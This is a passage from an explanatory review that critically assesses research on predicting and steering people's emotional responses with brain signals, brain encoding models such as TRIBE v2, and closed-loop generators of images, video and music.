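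The score did not differ significantly between happy and sad trials (a difference of 0.023, $p = 0.124$), and the instruction accounted for 0.40% of the variance. Musical training made a bigger difference ($d = 0.38$) than the emotion that people were trying to feel ($d = 0.12$). Some participants still said the music matched their intended emotion, but these reports were not systematically related to the signal, so user testimonials are poor evidence that such a system works.

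The researchers do not claim to have decoded emotion. They suggest that two electrodes may capture too little, that listening to music itself produces brain activity, and that asymmetry appears more reliably when people watch emotional films or respond to real incentives than when they imagine emotions. They also did not ask participants what they felt during the trials, so some may not have become happy or sad. The result is stronger evidence against this set-up than against EEG in general, which researchers have also used to guide image generators.

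As in any closed loop, the EEG changed the music while the music changed the EEG, so even a clear result from the experiment would have been hard to interpret. The researchers recommend playing some participants music made from another person's EEG. If these participants' signals changed in the same way as the others', the music's response to each listener's own EEG could not be the cause.

### Predicting a scan

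Scanners provide far more detail than two electrodes, but advertisers cannot scan their audiences. Brain encoding models, trained on recorded scans, can instead predict the brain activity that a new stimulus would evoke.

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, describe Meta's first model of this kind for video. It takes in a video's frames, soundtrack and transcript. Three existing AI models turn these into lists of numbers, and a further network learns to convert the numbers into fMRI activity in 1,000 patches of the brain, with one value for each patch every 1.49 seconds. The training data came from four people who had each spent more than 80 hours in a scanner watching the sitcom *Friends* and four films. The model won the 2025 Algonauts competition in predicting brain responses, which had 263 teams.

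Accuracy means the correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over all patches. It was 0.32 for unseen episodes of *Friends* and 0.21 for unfamiliar films, falling to 0.17 for silent Charlie Chaplin footage. Scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. After adjusting for this noise, d'Ascoli and colleagues report an average of 0.54, which they describe as 54% of the explainable variance. But the share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the model explains closer to 29%.

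d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe the successor, TRIBE v2. It predicts activity at 20,484 points on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and at 8,802 points in deeper regions, where its accuracy is two to three times lower. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) says that the model draws on more than 700 volunteers. Only 25 of them, with 452 hours of scans, supplied the training data, and the other 695 served to test it.

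In tests, v2 predicted the average brain response of a group well. In the cleanest dataset, its predictions correlated with the group average at nearly 0.4, about twice as high as a typical member's own scan did. This makes v2 useful for planning neuroscience experiments, as Meta intended, but much less useful for a system that tunes to individuals, because the released version gives the same prediction for everyone. It would predict the same response to a soundtrack for Omar, who liked slow ones, as for Maria and June, who liked fast ones.

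The model also treats the viewer as passive and has no input for smell or touch. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) compared v2's predictions with scans of people answering questions about charts. The model received the charts but not the questions, and its predictions matched the scans mainly in brain regions that handle perception. They may miss the parts of a response that depend on what the viewer is trying to do.

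### From a brain map to an "Emotion" score

TRIBE predicts brain activity rather than feelings, so somebody has to infer a mental state from activity in a region, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. This has the same problem as reading an emotion from a scowl, because most regions take part in many mental states. Greenbook's *Beware The Brain-Science Backlash*, an article for market researchers, reports that consultants told Frito-Lay its packaging made women feel guilty, based on activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. The company made major changes to its packaging. Neuroscientists associate that region with detecting errors, among other things, and know of no region specific to guilt.

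Marketers began using TRIBE v2 to score their content soon after Meta released it in March 2026, although Hollow Labs' *TRIBE v2*, a blog post, still called adoption minimal a month later. *TRIBE v2 — Creative Neural Scoring* shows an advert for a sales call. The advert scored 27.1 out of 100 overall and 45.2 for "Emotion", and scoring it cost about six cents. Scoring 500 versions would therefore cost about $30, so the tool could easily serve as a reward model. *How I turned Meta AI's brain scanner model* describes a search marketing tool that converts text to speech before scoring it. Its developer warns that the scores are a rough guide and don't guarantee a search ranking.

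Neuropeer's *Neural Simulation Engine* accepts any video link, and Neuropeer claims that its "Hook Score" predicts whether people will stop scrolling. The score supposedly compares activity in the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward, with activity in the anterior insula, which is involved in avoidance. The nucleus accumbens lies deep in the brain, but the 20,484 points that Neuropeer advertises are all on the cortex, so it is unclear where the reward half of the score comes from.

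### The replay test

Whatever these scores mean, they could still be useful if they predicted what audiences do. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) tested this on 48 YouTube videos in 11 categories, from music and comedy to science. For many popular videos, YouTube publishes a "most replayed" curve that shows the moments viewers return to. If predicted brain activity measures engagement, it should peak where the curve does.

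They ran the first minute of each video through the model and reduced each second's prediction to one number:

$$e_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} P_{t,v}^2}$$

$P_{t,v}$ is the predicted activity at point $v$ in second $t$, and $V$ is the number of points, 20,484. Squaring makes a strong dip count as much as a strong peak, so $e_t$ measures how far the whole cortex departs from its usual level.

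Sahu and Pandey removed a smooth trend over time from both $e_t$ and the replay curve, then correlated what was left. Without this step, the two could correlate even in a video whose content affected neither, because viewers often replay openings and predicted activity often declines over a clip. The partial correlation averaged 0.058 across the videos, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The soundtrack's loudness did about as well, at 0.040.

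Restricting the prediction to visual, auditory, frontal or other networks made little difference, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Neither the model's average score nor its peak score for a whole video predicted how many views or likes the video had.

The result is fairly good evidence against a useful effect, though not against a tiny one, because the study could rule out correlations above roughly 0.14 but not ones below 0.10. Noise in the replay curves does not explain the result, since they were reliable enough for an ideal predictor to have reached a correlation of about 0.9.

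### Where the 0.47 came from

Reducing predicted brain activity to a single number per second might lose important information, so Sahu and Pandey also trained a statistical model to predict replays from the full pattern of activity. They trained it on 47 videos, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every video. The correlation between predicted and actual replays was 0.47, which would be an impressive result for a commercial neural engagement score.

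To check it, they predicted the left-out video's replay curve without the brain data, using the average curve of the other videos. This prediction also reached 0.47. They then compared the statistical model's prediction for each video with the replay curves of different videos, and these mismatched pairs still correlated at 0.32.

The model had learned the usual shape of a replay curve, much as someone who knows that restaurants fill up at lunch and dinner can predict an unfamiliar restaurant's busy hours without reading its menu. The first correction had removed only a simple bend over time, but the shared shape was more complicated. When Sahu and Pandey used a more flexible correction, the correlation fell to 0.14 for the right videos and 0.15 for the wrong ones, so none of what remained was specific to a video's content.

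### Why it failed, and how far the result reaches

Sahu and Pandey attribute this to averaging, because a model trained to predict a group's typical response is rewarded for capturing what people and videos have in common and tends to lose what is distinctive. To find where the information was lost, they repeated the test on the three streams of numbers fed into the model. The visual stream predicted replays of the right video slightly better than replays of the wrong ones (0.12 against 0.05), but the sound and text streams did not. The visual difference is borderline, however ($p = 0.06$, or 0.004 with a different version of the visual model), so this part of the explanation is plausible but not established.

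Some earlier research had found that audiences prefer material that makes different viewers' brain activity rise and fall together. The released model can't represent separate viewers, so Sahu and Pandey built their own models of four people and measured how closely the four predictions agreed from second to second. This agreement had almost no correlation with replays either ($r = -0.04$).

The study's comparison of whole videos is weak because every video was already popular, with at least 80,000 views, so there were no unpopular ones to detect. The study used only the first minute of each video. The output covered only the cortex and left out the deep reward areas, which have the best evidence for forecasting. Replays are an imperfect measure of engagement, let alone of feeling, since people also go back to catch a word they missed.

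Sahu and Pandey describe the model they tested as the winner of the 2025 competition, but it seems to have been the later TRIBE v2. They name the released v2 files, and their output has v2's 20,484 points rather than the original's 1,000 patches. Their result therefore seems to apply to the model marketers are using.

Predicted brain activity works better for estimating what people will remember. *From Seeing to Remembering* (Dang, He and colleagues, 2026) used v2 to estimate how memorable a video would be, and had an AI agent rewrite the video generator's prompt over 20 rounds to raise the estimate. For 297 existing videos, the estimates had a 0.64 correlation with how well people remembered them. A user study supported the claim that the tuned videos were easier to remember.

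The brain step may contribute little of this. Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, compared v2's predicted brain activity with the visual features it starts from. The visual features predicted memorability better on one set of videos (0.59 against 0.54), and the brain predictions did better on another (0.42 against 0.37). Rodrigues had expected the brain predictions to win on the first set. A marketer who wants memorable videos could probably get most of the benefit from an ordinary vision model.

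### When measured brains forecast sales

Studies with real scans, in a field called neuroforecasting, have had more success. Berns and Moore (2012), in *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, scanned a small group of adolescents while they listened to songs by little-known artists, then tracked sales for three years. Activity in the ventral striatum, the reward region that contains the nucleus accumbens, correlated with later sales, but the adolescents' own ratings of the songs did not. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When brain beats behavior*, scanned people as they decided whether to back crowdfunding projects. Activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted which projects later got funded on the real site, but the participants' choices did not.

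The studies differ in more than whether brain activity was measured or predicted, so they don't establish that measured activity works and predicted activity fails. The successful ones used activity in a deep reward region to forecast which song or project would do well, while the replay test used activity in the cortex to forecast which second of a video people would return to. A fair comparison would use the same videos, brain regions and outcome, once with scans and once with predictions.

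The successes are also weaker evidence about feelings than they seem. If a brain signal forecasts sales and ratings don't, the signal is tracking something that the ratings miss. It might be a feeling that people can't or won't report, or a readiness to act that involves little conscious feeling. An advertiser doesn't need to know which it is, but anyone who claims that a machine detected an emotion does.

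### Raising a signal and changing a feeling

An optimiser rewarded for changing a bodily signal will use whatever changes it most easily. Pupils widen when people are aroused, so a designer might reward an image generator for widening them. But an arousing picture usually widens the pupil by less than half a millimetre, while going from bright light to darkness can widen it by several millimetres. The generator would soon learn to make dark pictures, and its score would keep rising even though viewers might feel no more aroused. Similarly, a system rewarded for raising skin conductance might learn to play sudden loud noises.

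Researchers can hold brightness and loudness constant to rule out the simplest ways a system could raise its measurements without changing how people feel. A stronger check is to compare the tuned stimulus with an ordinary one in new people, using a measure the system wasn't tuned to raise. If the system tuned a video using skin conductance, researchers could ask new viewers how they feel. If it used ratings, they could look for changes in later behaviour, since people may rate a clip as happy because it looks happy, not because it makes them feel happy.

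A system can also miss a feeling, because a flat signal doesn't show that a person felt nothing. Some of the volunteers in Colombia may have felt very sad as they spent their 30 seconds remembering a death in the family, while the score from their two electrodes barely changed.

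## Can generated images be tuned to change a viewer's mood?

Researchers can now tune generated pictures to make viewers report stronger feelings. But many of the best-known experiments changed something else, such as how strongly neurons fired or what people thought they saw. Most of the results about feelings also don't clearly show a change in mood, because participants rated each picture within seconds of seeing it and moods last longer than that.

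### Driving neurons in monkeys

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT designed images that made chosen neurons in monkeys fire more than ordinary pictures did. They used an artificial neural network that had learned to recognise objects from about 1.3 million labelled images and whose structure resembles the ventral stream, a visual pathway in the brain. They used the network to predict how neurons at each recording site would respond to a picture, and searched for patterns with the highest predicted response. They then showed those patterns to three macaques with electrodes in their brains.

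According to Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys' brain cells*, the generated patterns excited neurons more than any real-world picture did at 40 of 59 sites. The patterns generally made neurons fire 39% more than their strongest response to a real-world picture. In a second test, the researchers tried to excite one site while keeping activity low at others, and the patterns did this better than real-world pictures at 25 of 33 sites.

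The 39% figure depends on which pictures the patterns were compared with. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* describes what appear to be the same recordings. The natural-looking set consisted of 640 grey images, each showing a computer-rendered object, such as a car or a piece of fruit, over an unrelated background. A larger and more varied set of photographs might have included some that made the neurons respond more strongly.

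The researchers controlled the firing of neurons but did not measure what the monkeys felt, so the extra firing could have gone with any emotion or none. They measured firing rates in V4, a middle stage of visual processing that is sensitive to colour and complex shapes, over a tenth of a second shortly after each picture appeared. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that Bashivan said using images to help people with mood disorders would require a good model of the neurons involved in experiencing emotions. At the time, the team was extending its model to a visual area that feeds into the amygdala, a region that helps to process emotions.

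### From visual areas to the amygdala

Other researchers have since designed images to target the amygdala. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes pictures evolved to excite a computer model of the amygdala. The *NeuroVolve* team also tested its pictures on people in a scanner.

The team started with 65 photographs that should have had almost no effect on the amygdala, and altered each one twice, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it. They used a second brain model, which had not guided the changes, to decide when to stop and which version to keep. This made it less likely that the final images merely exploited the first model's mistakes. The images meant to raise the response were mostly faces with strong expressions, including smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. The images meant to lower it showed buildings and vehicles,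 with no people.

Six new volunteers then saw all the generated images, mixed with natural photographs. The images meant to raise amygdala activity did raise it, compared with the photographs they came from ($p < 0.001$). The images meant to lower it produced lower activity on average, but this could have been chance ($p = 0.088$). Amygdala activity did not differ detectably between the best generated images and the 65 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000 ($p = 0.87$).

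A stronger amygdala response does not necessarily mean a stronger feeling. In *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience*, Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2024) note that the amygdala may coordinate bodily arousal and reactions to threats without producing the conscious sense of fear. The scanner experiment's main outcome was amygdala activity, not fear or any other feeling.

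*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of search to video. The system writes prompts by choosing one option from each of several lists, such as subject, lighting, mood and camera movement. It makes a picture or a two-second video from each prompt, and a brain encoding model predicts how strongly a chosen visual region would respond. The system keeps the top 30% of prompts, mixes their options and randomly changes some. To save time, it first searches for a good still image and then for the best way to make it move.

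Movement raised the predicted response in every region that Tang and colleagues tested, especially in an area that processes motion. In one demonstration, the search began with a picture of two stacked plasticine discs, which acquired face-like features and began to interact when the target was a region involved in social perception. But the same encoding model guided the search and scored the final videos, and nobody watched them in a scanner. The "mood" option in the prompts refers to the look of the video, not the viewer's mood.

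### MindPilot step by step

MindPilot, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tries to steer a whole person's response without electrodes in the brain. Its goal is to find the image $u$ that maximises

$$\text{sim}\big(f(g(u)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Here $g(u)$ is the EEG that the image evokes, $f$ is a network that turns the EEG into a list of features, and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the list that the system wants to match. The similarity is highest when the two lists have the same pattern. The search runs in rounds:

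1. The system picks some candidate images, at random in the first round.
2. It obtains an EEG response to each one, either from a person wearing electrodes or from a model that predicts EEG from images.
3. It compares the features of each response with the target and gives the image a score.
4. It raises the selection scores of the best images, and gives a little credit to other images that resemble them.
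5. It makes new images from the high scorers, adds them to the pool and starts again.

In step 4, an image that has just earned a similarity of $r$ has its selection score $S$ changed to

$$S' = (1-\alpha)S + \alpha r$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. Suppose there are 600 images, which all start with a score of 1/600, and one of them earns a similarity of 0.8. Its new score is about 0.08. The chance of drawing an image is proportional to $e^{S}$, so this image becomes only about 8% likelier to come up than one that earned nothing. Such small steps suit a signal as noisy as EEG, since one lucky reading can't take over the search. (The code includes a further adjustment to the rewards, so the actual steps may be larger.)

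Step 5 relies on the surrogate, the statistical model that predicts scores for unseen images. MindPilot represents each picture as a list of numbers that captures its content. It uses the surrogate to find which way to shift those numbers to raise the expected score, and an image generator turns the shifted list into a picture. The system also mixes the numbers of two successful images, as in the soundtrack example, which combined one track's tempo with another's strings. It keeps the original images and adds some unused pictures from the pool so that the search doesn't narrow too soon.

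Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on predicted EEG instead of people. In these tests, they compared EEG-guided images with control images that were guided at random. After ten rounds, the EEG-guided images scored 0.71 for similarity in content to the target picture, and the control images scored 0.57. This is decent evidence that the loop can follow a simulated brain signal, though the best simulation only partly matched real recordings (a correlation of 0.34).

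### Two human tasks with different signals

Li and colleagues also ran two experiments on the same ten people. One was about emotion, but only the other used EEG to choose the images.

In the matching task, participants spent a minute memorising a target picture and then looked at a series of images for five seconds each, while their EEG guided the search for a match in real time. They also rated how similar each image was to the picture they remembered, but these ratings served only to check the system's progress. The ratings rose over the ten rounds. When the researchers analysed whether EEG scores agreed with the ratings, they excluded four of the ten people because of poor recordings, but documented no numerical cut-off for doing so. The task had some success in steering images towards a remembered picture, but this concerns perception, not mood.

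In the emotion task, participants saw each image for two seconds, and the system chose the next ones from their pleasantness ratings alone. The mean rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale of 0 to 1. The correlation of 0.714 from the same task is between the ratings that the surrogate model predicted for one participant, Participant 4, and the ratings that participant gave. It measures how well the system predicted one person's ratings, not how much anyone's feelings changed.

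The rise to 0.60 could have causes other than the system learning to make people happier. Participants might have drifted towards higher ratings as they got used to the task, or tried to be helpful because the researchers had told them the study's goals. A control sequence of randomly chosen images would help to rule out drift, and hiding which sequence was which would make it harder for participants to give the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. Li and colleagues report a random-guidance control only for simulated EEG, not for the emotion task.

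Even if the rise was real, generating new images may have contributed little to it. The search began with a pool of 127 pictures, most of them from databases that psychologists use to evoke particular emotions, so it contained both pleasant and unpleasant ones. Suppose ratings of the pool followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure). Showing someone only their favorite of every three random pictures would then give an average rating of about 0.62, without any new images.

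### Evolving a frightening animal

Valevicius and colleagues ran a smaller and simpler experiment that included the missing control. Twenty people looked at generated images of animals and rated how afraid each one made them on a 10-point scale, while a wearable device measured their skin conductance. The system made eight images at a time and used the responses to produce the next eight, for ten generations.

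Each person went through three versions of this procedure. One scored images by the person's fear ratings, another by their skin conductance, and the third at random. Over the last three generations, people rated images evolved from fear ratings 1.67 points higher for fear than images evolved from random scores ($p < 0.001$). Drift should have affected both sequences, so it doesn't easily explain the gap. This is the clearest evidence here that a closed loop can generate images that raise a reported feeling, although it comes from only 20 people.

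Images evolved from skin conductance were no more frightening than the random ones (a difference of 0.05 points, $p = 0.94$). But like the images evolved from fear ratings, they mostly turned into insects, while the random sequence tended towards mammals.

When the researchers let the system vary all 768 numbers that described an image, the pictures did not settle on any target. A person rating only 80 pictures in each sequence can't provide enough feedback to explore every possible image. The researchers then analysed 2,700 animal pictures and kept only the 80 directions in which animals differ most. With this change, the images converged within about six generations.

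This also limits what the experiment shows about tuning. The loop could change the animal but not compose an eerie landscape or make a kitchen look sinister. It mostly learned that people fear insects more than mammals, and a short questionnaire might have revealed much of that.

### A library of 847 emotional images

Researchers have also generated emotional images without adjusting them to the viewer's reactions. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images* (Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 847 generated images for psychology experiments. It covers 12 categories, including amusement, awe, disgust, craving, sadness and two kinds of love, with a neutral category for comparison.

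The team began with photographs that had produced strong reactions, taken from existing databases. A language model described each photograph, and an image generator made a new picture from the description. The team added ideas of its own and repaired details such as hands and faces. It also adapted some pictures to different cultures, ages and sexes. Researchers from the relevant regions checked the cultural versions, and the team corrected about a third of them.

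Six online studies tested the images with 2,470 participants from 58 countries. In the first, 589 people each saw 12 standard photographs and 12 generated images based on such photographs. Each image appeared for four seconds, and a smaller copy stayed on the screen while participants rated it. The generated images were as effective as the standard ones. Versions adapted to a participant's culture were slightly better at evoking the intended emotion than unadapted ones, but changing the sex or age of the people in a picture made little difference.

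The comparison is fair to the generated images, but matching existing pictures is a modest standard. Behnke and colleagues call the effects of existing pictures small, and cite earlier work in which the pictures raised positive feelings from 2.72 to 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 5. A generator that matches them should have similarly small effects. Generated images could also match existing pictures overall but have weaker effects on particular emotions. For example, many commercial generators restrict gore and violence, which could make strong disgust or fear harder to produce.

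Viewers may notice the gain from a better image even when the measured effect is small. Some participants compared their reactions to two matching images shown side by side. From these comparisons, the researchers estimated that the smallest difference people could feel was between 0.05 and 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the feeling.

The obvious next step is to let software refine the picture. Aghazadeh, Malakouti and Kovashka (2026), in *Sense it with your eyes*, did this for adverts meant to evoke a physical sensation, such as the coldness of a drink. One AI agent proposes edits, another turns them into instructions for an image editor, and a third judges the result. They repeat this until the third agent finds no fault or the conversation reaches its limit. The team's automatic score for how well an image evokes a sensation agreed closely with human annotators (0.8, where 1 is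 perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the annotators were labelling what an advert evokes. Their labels don't show that an ice cube in a picture made anybody thirsty or sold a drink. (Systems that learn from clicks on adverts are a separate case, which comes later.)

### Small changes to pixels

All the images so far had visible content, such as a smile or an insect, that could explain their effect. Other researchers make only slight changes to existing pictures. Their work grew out of adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to pixels that cause an image classifier to mistake, say, a bear for a truck. People usually still see the same bear, with a bit of noise.

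Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether that noise affects people too. In each of their main experiments, nearly 400 people saw two almost identical copies of a picture and could look for as long as they liked. They chose, for instance, which copy looked more like a cat, even when the picture contained no cat. One copy had pixel changes that made classifiers more likely to label it a cat. The other had the same changes flipped from left to right, which kept the amount of noise equal but meant the pattern no longer fitted the picture.

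People chose the copy with the fitted pattern 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In a related experiment the bias was 3 to 5 points. No pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and in some versions none changed by more than 2. The result is convincing because the flipped control rules out a preference for the noisier picture. But people were forced to choose between two copies that most of them would call the same, so a bias of a few points might not matter to somebody scrolling past one picture.

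Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a far larger effect. They used networks trained to resist adversarial changes. Fooling such a network requires changes that resemble real features of another object, which is probably why the same changes fool people. Participants saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

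With the largest change allowed in the main tests, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in this work, the largest change allowed averages about 8% of that range for each value. This is a small numerical difference, but it can be plain to see. A dog picture altered towards "bird" may show something that looks like a bird.

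Neither team asked how the pictures made people feel. A researcher could replace the cat classifier with a model that predicts pleasantness, then search for small changes that make a photograph slightly more cheerful or unsettling. The perception results make this worth testing, but they don't show that it would work, because making people see a hint of a cat in a picture is very different from changing their mood.

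### Faces matched to one person's taste

One EEG study generated images based on attraction, a response that is closer to a feeling. Michiel Spapé, Tuukka Ruotsalo and colleagues in Helsinki and Copenhagen showed 30 volunteers generated portraits, one at a time, and asked them to focus on the faces they found attractive. The University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder* compares this to swiping on a dating app without moving a finger. A program learned to recognise each volunteer's brain response to attractive faces, then combined the features of those faces to generate new ones for that person.

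The volunteers then judged the new faces alongside matched controls. The new faces fit their preferences with over 80% accuracy. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which faces were which, so a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain the result.

The instructions probably made the decoding easier. The volunteers were looking for attractive faces, so the EEG could pick up the moment they noticed one, as it might if they had been looking for people with glasses. Detecting attraction in someone who is just browsing is a different task. The experiment also matched each volunteer's existing taste, and did not try to change it or improve anyone's mood. *EEGFaceSem* (2026) describes a dataset that pairs EEG from 30 people with generated faces, which other groups can use to train similar systems.

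### What each study changed

None of these experiments measured a choice with consequences, such as a purchase. In the pixel experiments, participants answered questions about what a picture showed.

| Study | Kind of change | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, in Science News | Neurons | Firing 39% higher in monkeys | Strongest response to real-world pictures |
| *NeuroVolve* | Brain activity | Higher amygdala response in six people | Above the starting photographs, level with the best ones |
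| Tang and colleagues | Predicted brain activity only | Higher predicted response in visual areas | Real videos, scored by the same model |
| Li and colleagues, matching task | Perception | Images rated closer to a remembered picture | Earlier rounds |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Perception | Bias of 3 to 7 percentage points | Chance, with near-identical copies |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Perception | Target animal chosen 60% of the time | 11% by chance |
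| Li and colleagues, emotion task | Reported feeling | Pleasantness up from 0.45 to 0.60 | Earlier rounds only |
| Valevicius and colleagues | Reported feeling | Fear 1.67 points higher out of 10 | Images evolved at random |
| Behnke and colleagues | Reported feeling | Intended emotions evoked | Equal to standard photographs |
| Spapé, Ruotsalo and colleagues, from the University of Helsinki | Reported preference | Over 80% match with personal taste | Matched control faces |
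| Aghazadeh and colleagues | Predicted sensation only | Higher automatic scores for adverts | Other image generators |

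## Can generated music and voices be tuned to change a listener's mood?

A soundtrack can run for minutes, so it has more time to change a mood than a picture that appears for a few seconds. Music generators can make tracks that listeners hear as calm or lively, and people report stronger feelings with some tracks than with others. Tuning the music to one listener's reactions is harder. Researchers have built systems that do this, but they have not yet shown that the tuning helps.

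### Tempo, mode and the other controls

Fast, loud music usually sounds more excited than slow, quiet music, and a major key usually sounds happier than a minor one. In *How Well Do Generative Music Models Follow Emotion Conditioning?*, Heydari (2026) links valence (how pleasant an emotion is) to mode (major or minor) and harmony, and arousal (how intense it is) to tempo, loudness and energy. Articulation (whether a player cuts notes short or joins them smoothly) and timbre (the quality that makes a piano and a violin sound different on the same note) also affect the emotion music conveys.

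Listeners' expectations are harder to control. They partly predict the next beat or chord, and a composer can deliver it, delay it or replace it. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, cite evidence that these expectations, along with small variations in a performer's timing, affect what listeners feel. A prompt for a slow piano piece gives the generator little guidance on when to surprise the listener.

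Most systems steer the generator with words. In *Wearable Music2Emotion* (2025), Zhao, Yi and colleagues used a one-sentence template with slots for valence, arousal, instrument or style, overall tone and occasion. For example, "A happy, energetic piece with guitar and drums, exciting enough for a party" would fit the template. *LARA-Gen* (2025) instead uses numbers for valence and arousal, because a word like "happy" is ambiguous.

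Heydari tested how closely three generators follow emotional instructions. Software estimated the valence and arousal of 1,000 existing tracks and chose emotion words for each. The generators received those words with a description of the track, and the same software estimated the emotion of the new music. For MusicGen, a generator from Meta, the estimates for the new and original tracks correlated at 0.67 for arousal and 0.52 for valence. Giving a generator the original audio instead of a text prompt worked worse, and with InspireMusic, another of the three, the correlations were close to zero.

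Heydari concludes that generators follow valence more reliably than arousal, because the average error was smaller for valence (for MusicGen, 0.74 against 0.98 for arousal). But with text prompts, all three generators had higher correlations for arousal. Both results make sense if the original tracks differed less in valence, since a generator could then keep its valence error small by making everything moderately pleasant. If so, arousal is easier to steer. *Story2MIDI* (2025), which describes a program that writes music to fit a text, reports a very small listening test that supports this. The four listeners' ratings matched the intended arousal 70% of the time and the intended valence 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

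Heydari's test had no human listeners. The same program supplied both the emotion words and the scores, so the results would not reveal any mistake it makes consistently.

### What listeners felt after the screening

Zhao and colleagues generated 236 clips with MusicGen, discarded 79 with faults such as long silences, and had ten volunteers rate the rest for valence and arousal. They kept the 101 clips whose ratings were close enough to the intended emotion. The current dataset covers 44 participants, who listened with their eyes closed while a headband recorded EEG and used light to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain.

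Most participants' ratings matched the intended emotion. This is good evidence that a generator can supply emotional music once people have screened it, but fewer than half of the clips passed. Calm, pleasant music was the hardest to produce. The team had to accept clips further from the target to have enough, and participants still found some more arousing than intended.

The four groups of clips (combinations of high or low valence and arousal) differed most clearly in articulation and pitch range, and less clearly in mode and tempo. They showed no detectable difference in whether melodies rose or fell. Timbre may explain part of the articulation result, because the team calculated articulation from how often the sound wave crosses zero, and bright or noisy timbres also raise that number.

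How much people liked a clip correlated at 0.60 with how pleasant it made them feel, but at only 0.02 with how aroused they felt. A system that learned only from likes would tend to choose pleasant music, but it would get almost no information about whether the music calmed or excited people, so it would be poorly suited to choosing music for bedtime.

The headband signals were only moderately informative. In people it had not been trained on, a classifier using all of them distinguished high from low valence 66% of the time and high from low arousal 72% of the time. A closed loop that relied on this classifier would be wrong about whether the listener found the music pleasant about one time in three.

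In the pilot study *Effect of AI-composed music on emotional and physiological states in healthy volunteers* (2026), 30 people heard ten minutes of AI-composed music meant to be pleasant and calming. Their reported arousal fell by a median of one point, and their reported valence did not change significantly ($p = 0.077$). However, their heart-rate variability, which tends to rise as people relax, fell. The pilot compared the volunteers' states before and after the music, so sitting still for ten minutes could explain the drop in reported arousal. People who liked classical music, the closest genre to what they heard, tended to report higher valence afterwards.

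### The same videos with different soundtracks

In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025), 88 people in Barcelona watched 14 short videos, including a ski film, a dark film trailer and an ice cream advert. One group heard human-composed film music. A second heard music that Stable Audio, a commercial generator, made from keywords about each video. A third heard music that Stable Audio made from only ratings of valence, arousal and specific emotions. Ten people had supplied the keywords and ratings after watching the videos in silence. The researchers also used the ratings to pick the human-composed tracks.

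| Average | Human music | AI, from keywords | AI, from emotion ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil width (mm) | 4.20 | 4.37 | 4.31 |
| Reported arousal (1–9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| Reported valence (1–9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 |
| Skin impedance (thousand ohms) | 345 | 439 | 287 |

Listeners to both kinds of AI music had significantly wider pupils and reported significantly higher arousal than listeners to human music. Valence did not differ ($p = 0.955$). The skin measurements partly conflict with these results. Higher impedance indicates lower arousal, and impedance was highest in the group that heard music made from keywords, even though that group also had the widest pupils.

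The differences are probably less certain than the $p$-values suggest. The test statistics for arousal are about what one would get by treating all 1,232 viewings as independent, but each person contributed 14 of them. People also differ a lot in their usual pupil size and skin impedance, so the average pupil size of two groups of about 30 could easily differ by a tenth or two of a millimetre before any music played.

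Fišer and colleagues chose or generated every soundtrack to match the emotion of the silent video, not to increase arousal. Participants found the human music more familiar, and the researchers suggest that unfamiliar music takes more effort to process, which would also widen the pupils. They didn't ask which soundtrack participants preferred.

### Preferred tracks and effective tracks

Lecamwasam, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Ray Chaudhuri, of the wellness music company Myndstream, did ask about preference. In an online study, 152 people heard two calm and two upbeat instrumental tracks, each a minute long. In each pair, one track came from Suno, a commercial music generator, and a Myndstream composer wrote the other from the same brief. Some participants saw correct labels for the tracks' sources, some saw the labels swapped and some saw none. Participants chose which track in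 each pair they preferred and which better conveyed the target emotion.

The raw counts appear in the preprint, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), *Exploring Listeners' Perceptions of AI-Generated and Human-Composed Music for Functional Emotional Applications*. Added up across the three groups, they are as follows (the remaining participants chose neither track or gave an unclear answer):

| Pair | Preferred AI | Preferred human | AI more effective | Human more effective |
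|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 92 | 49 | 69 | 69 |
| Upbeat | 64 | 83 | 34 | 110 |
| Both | 156 | 132 | 103 | 179 |

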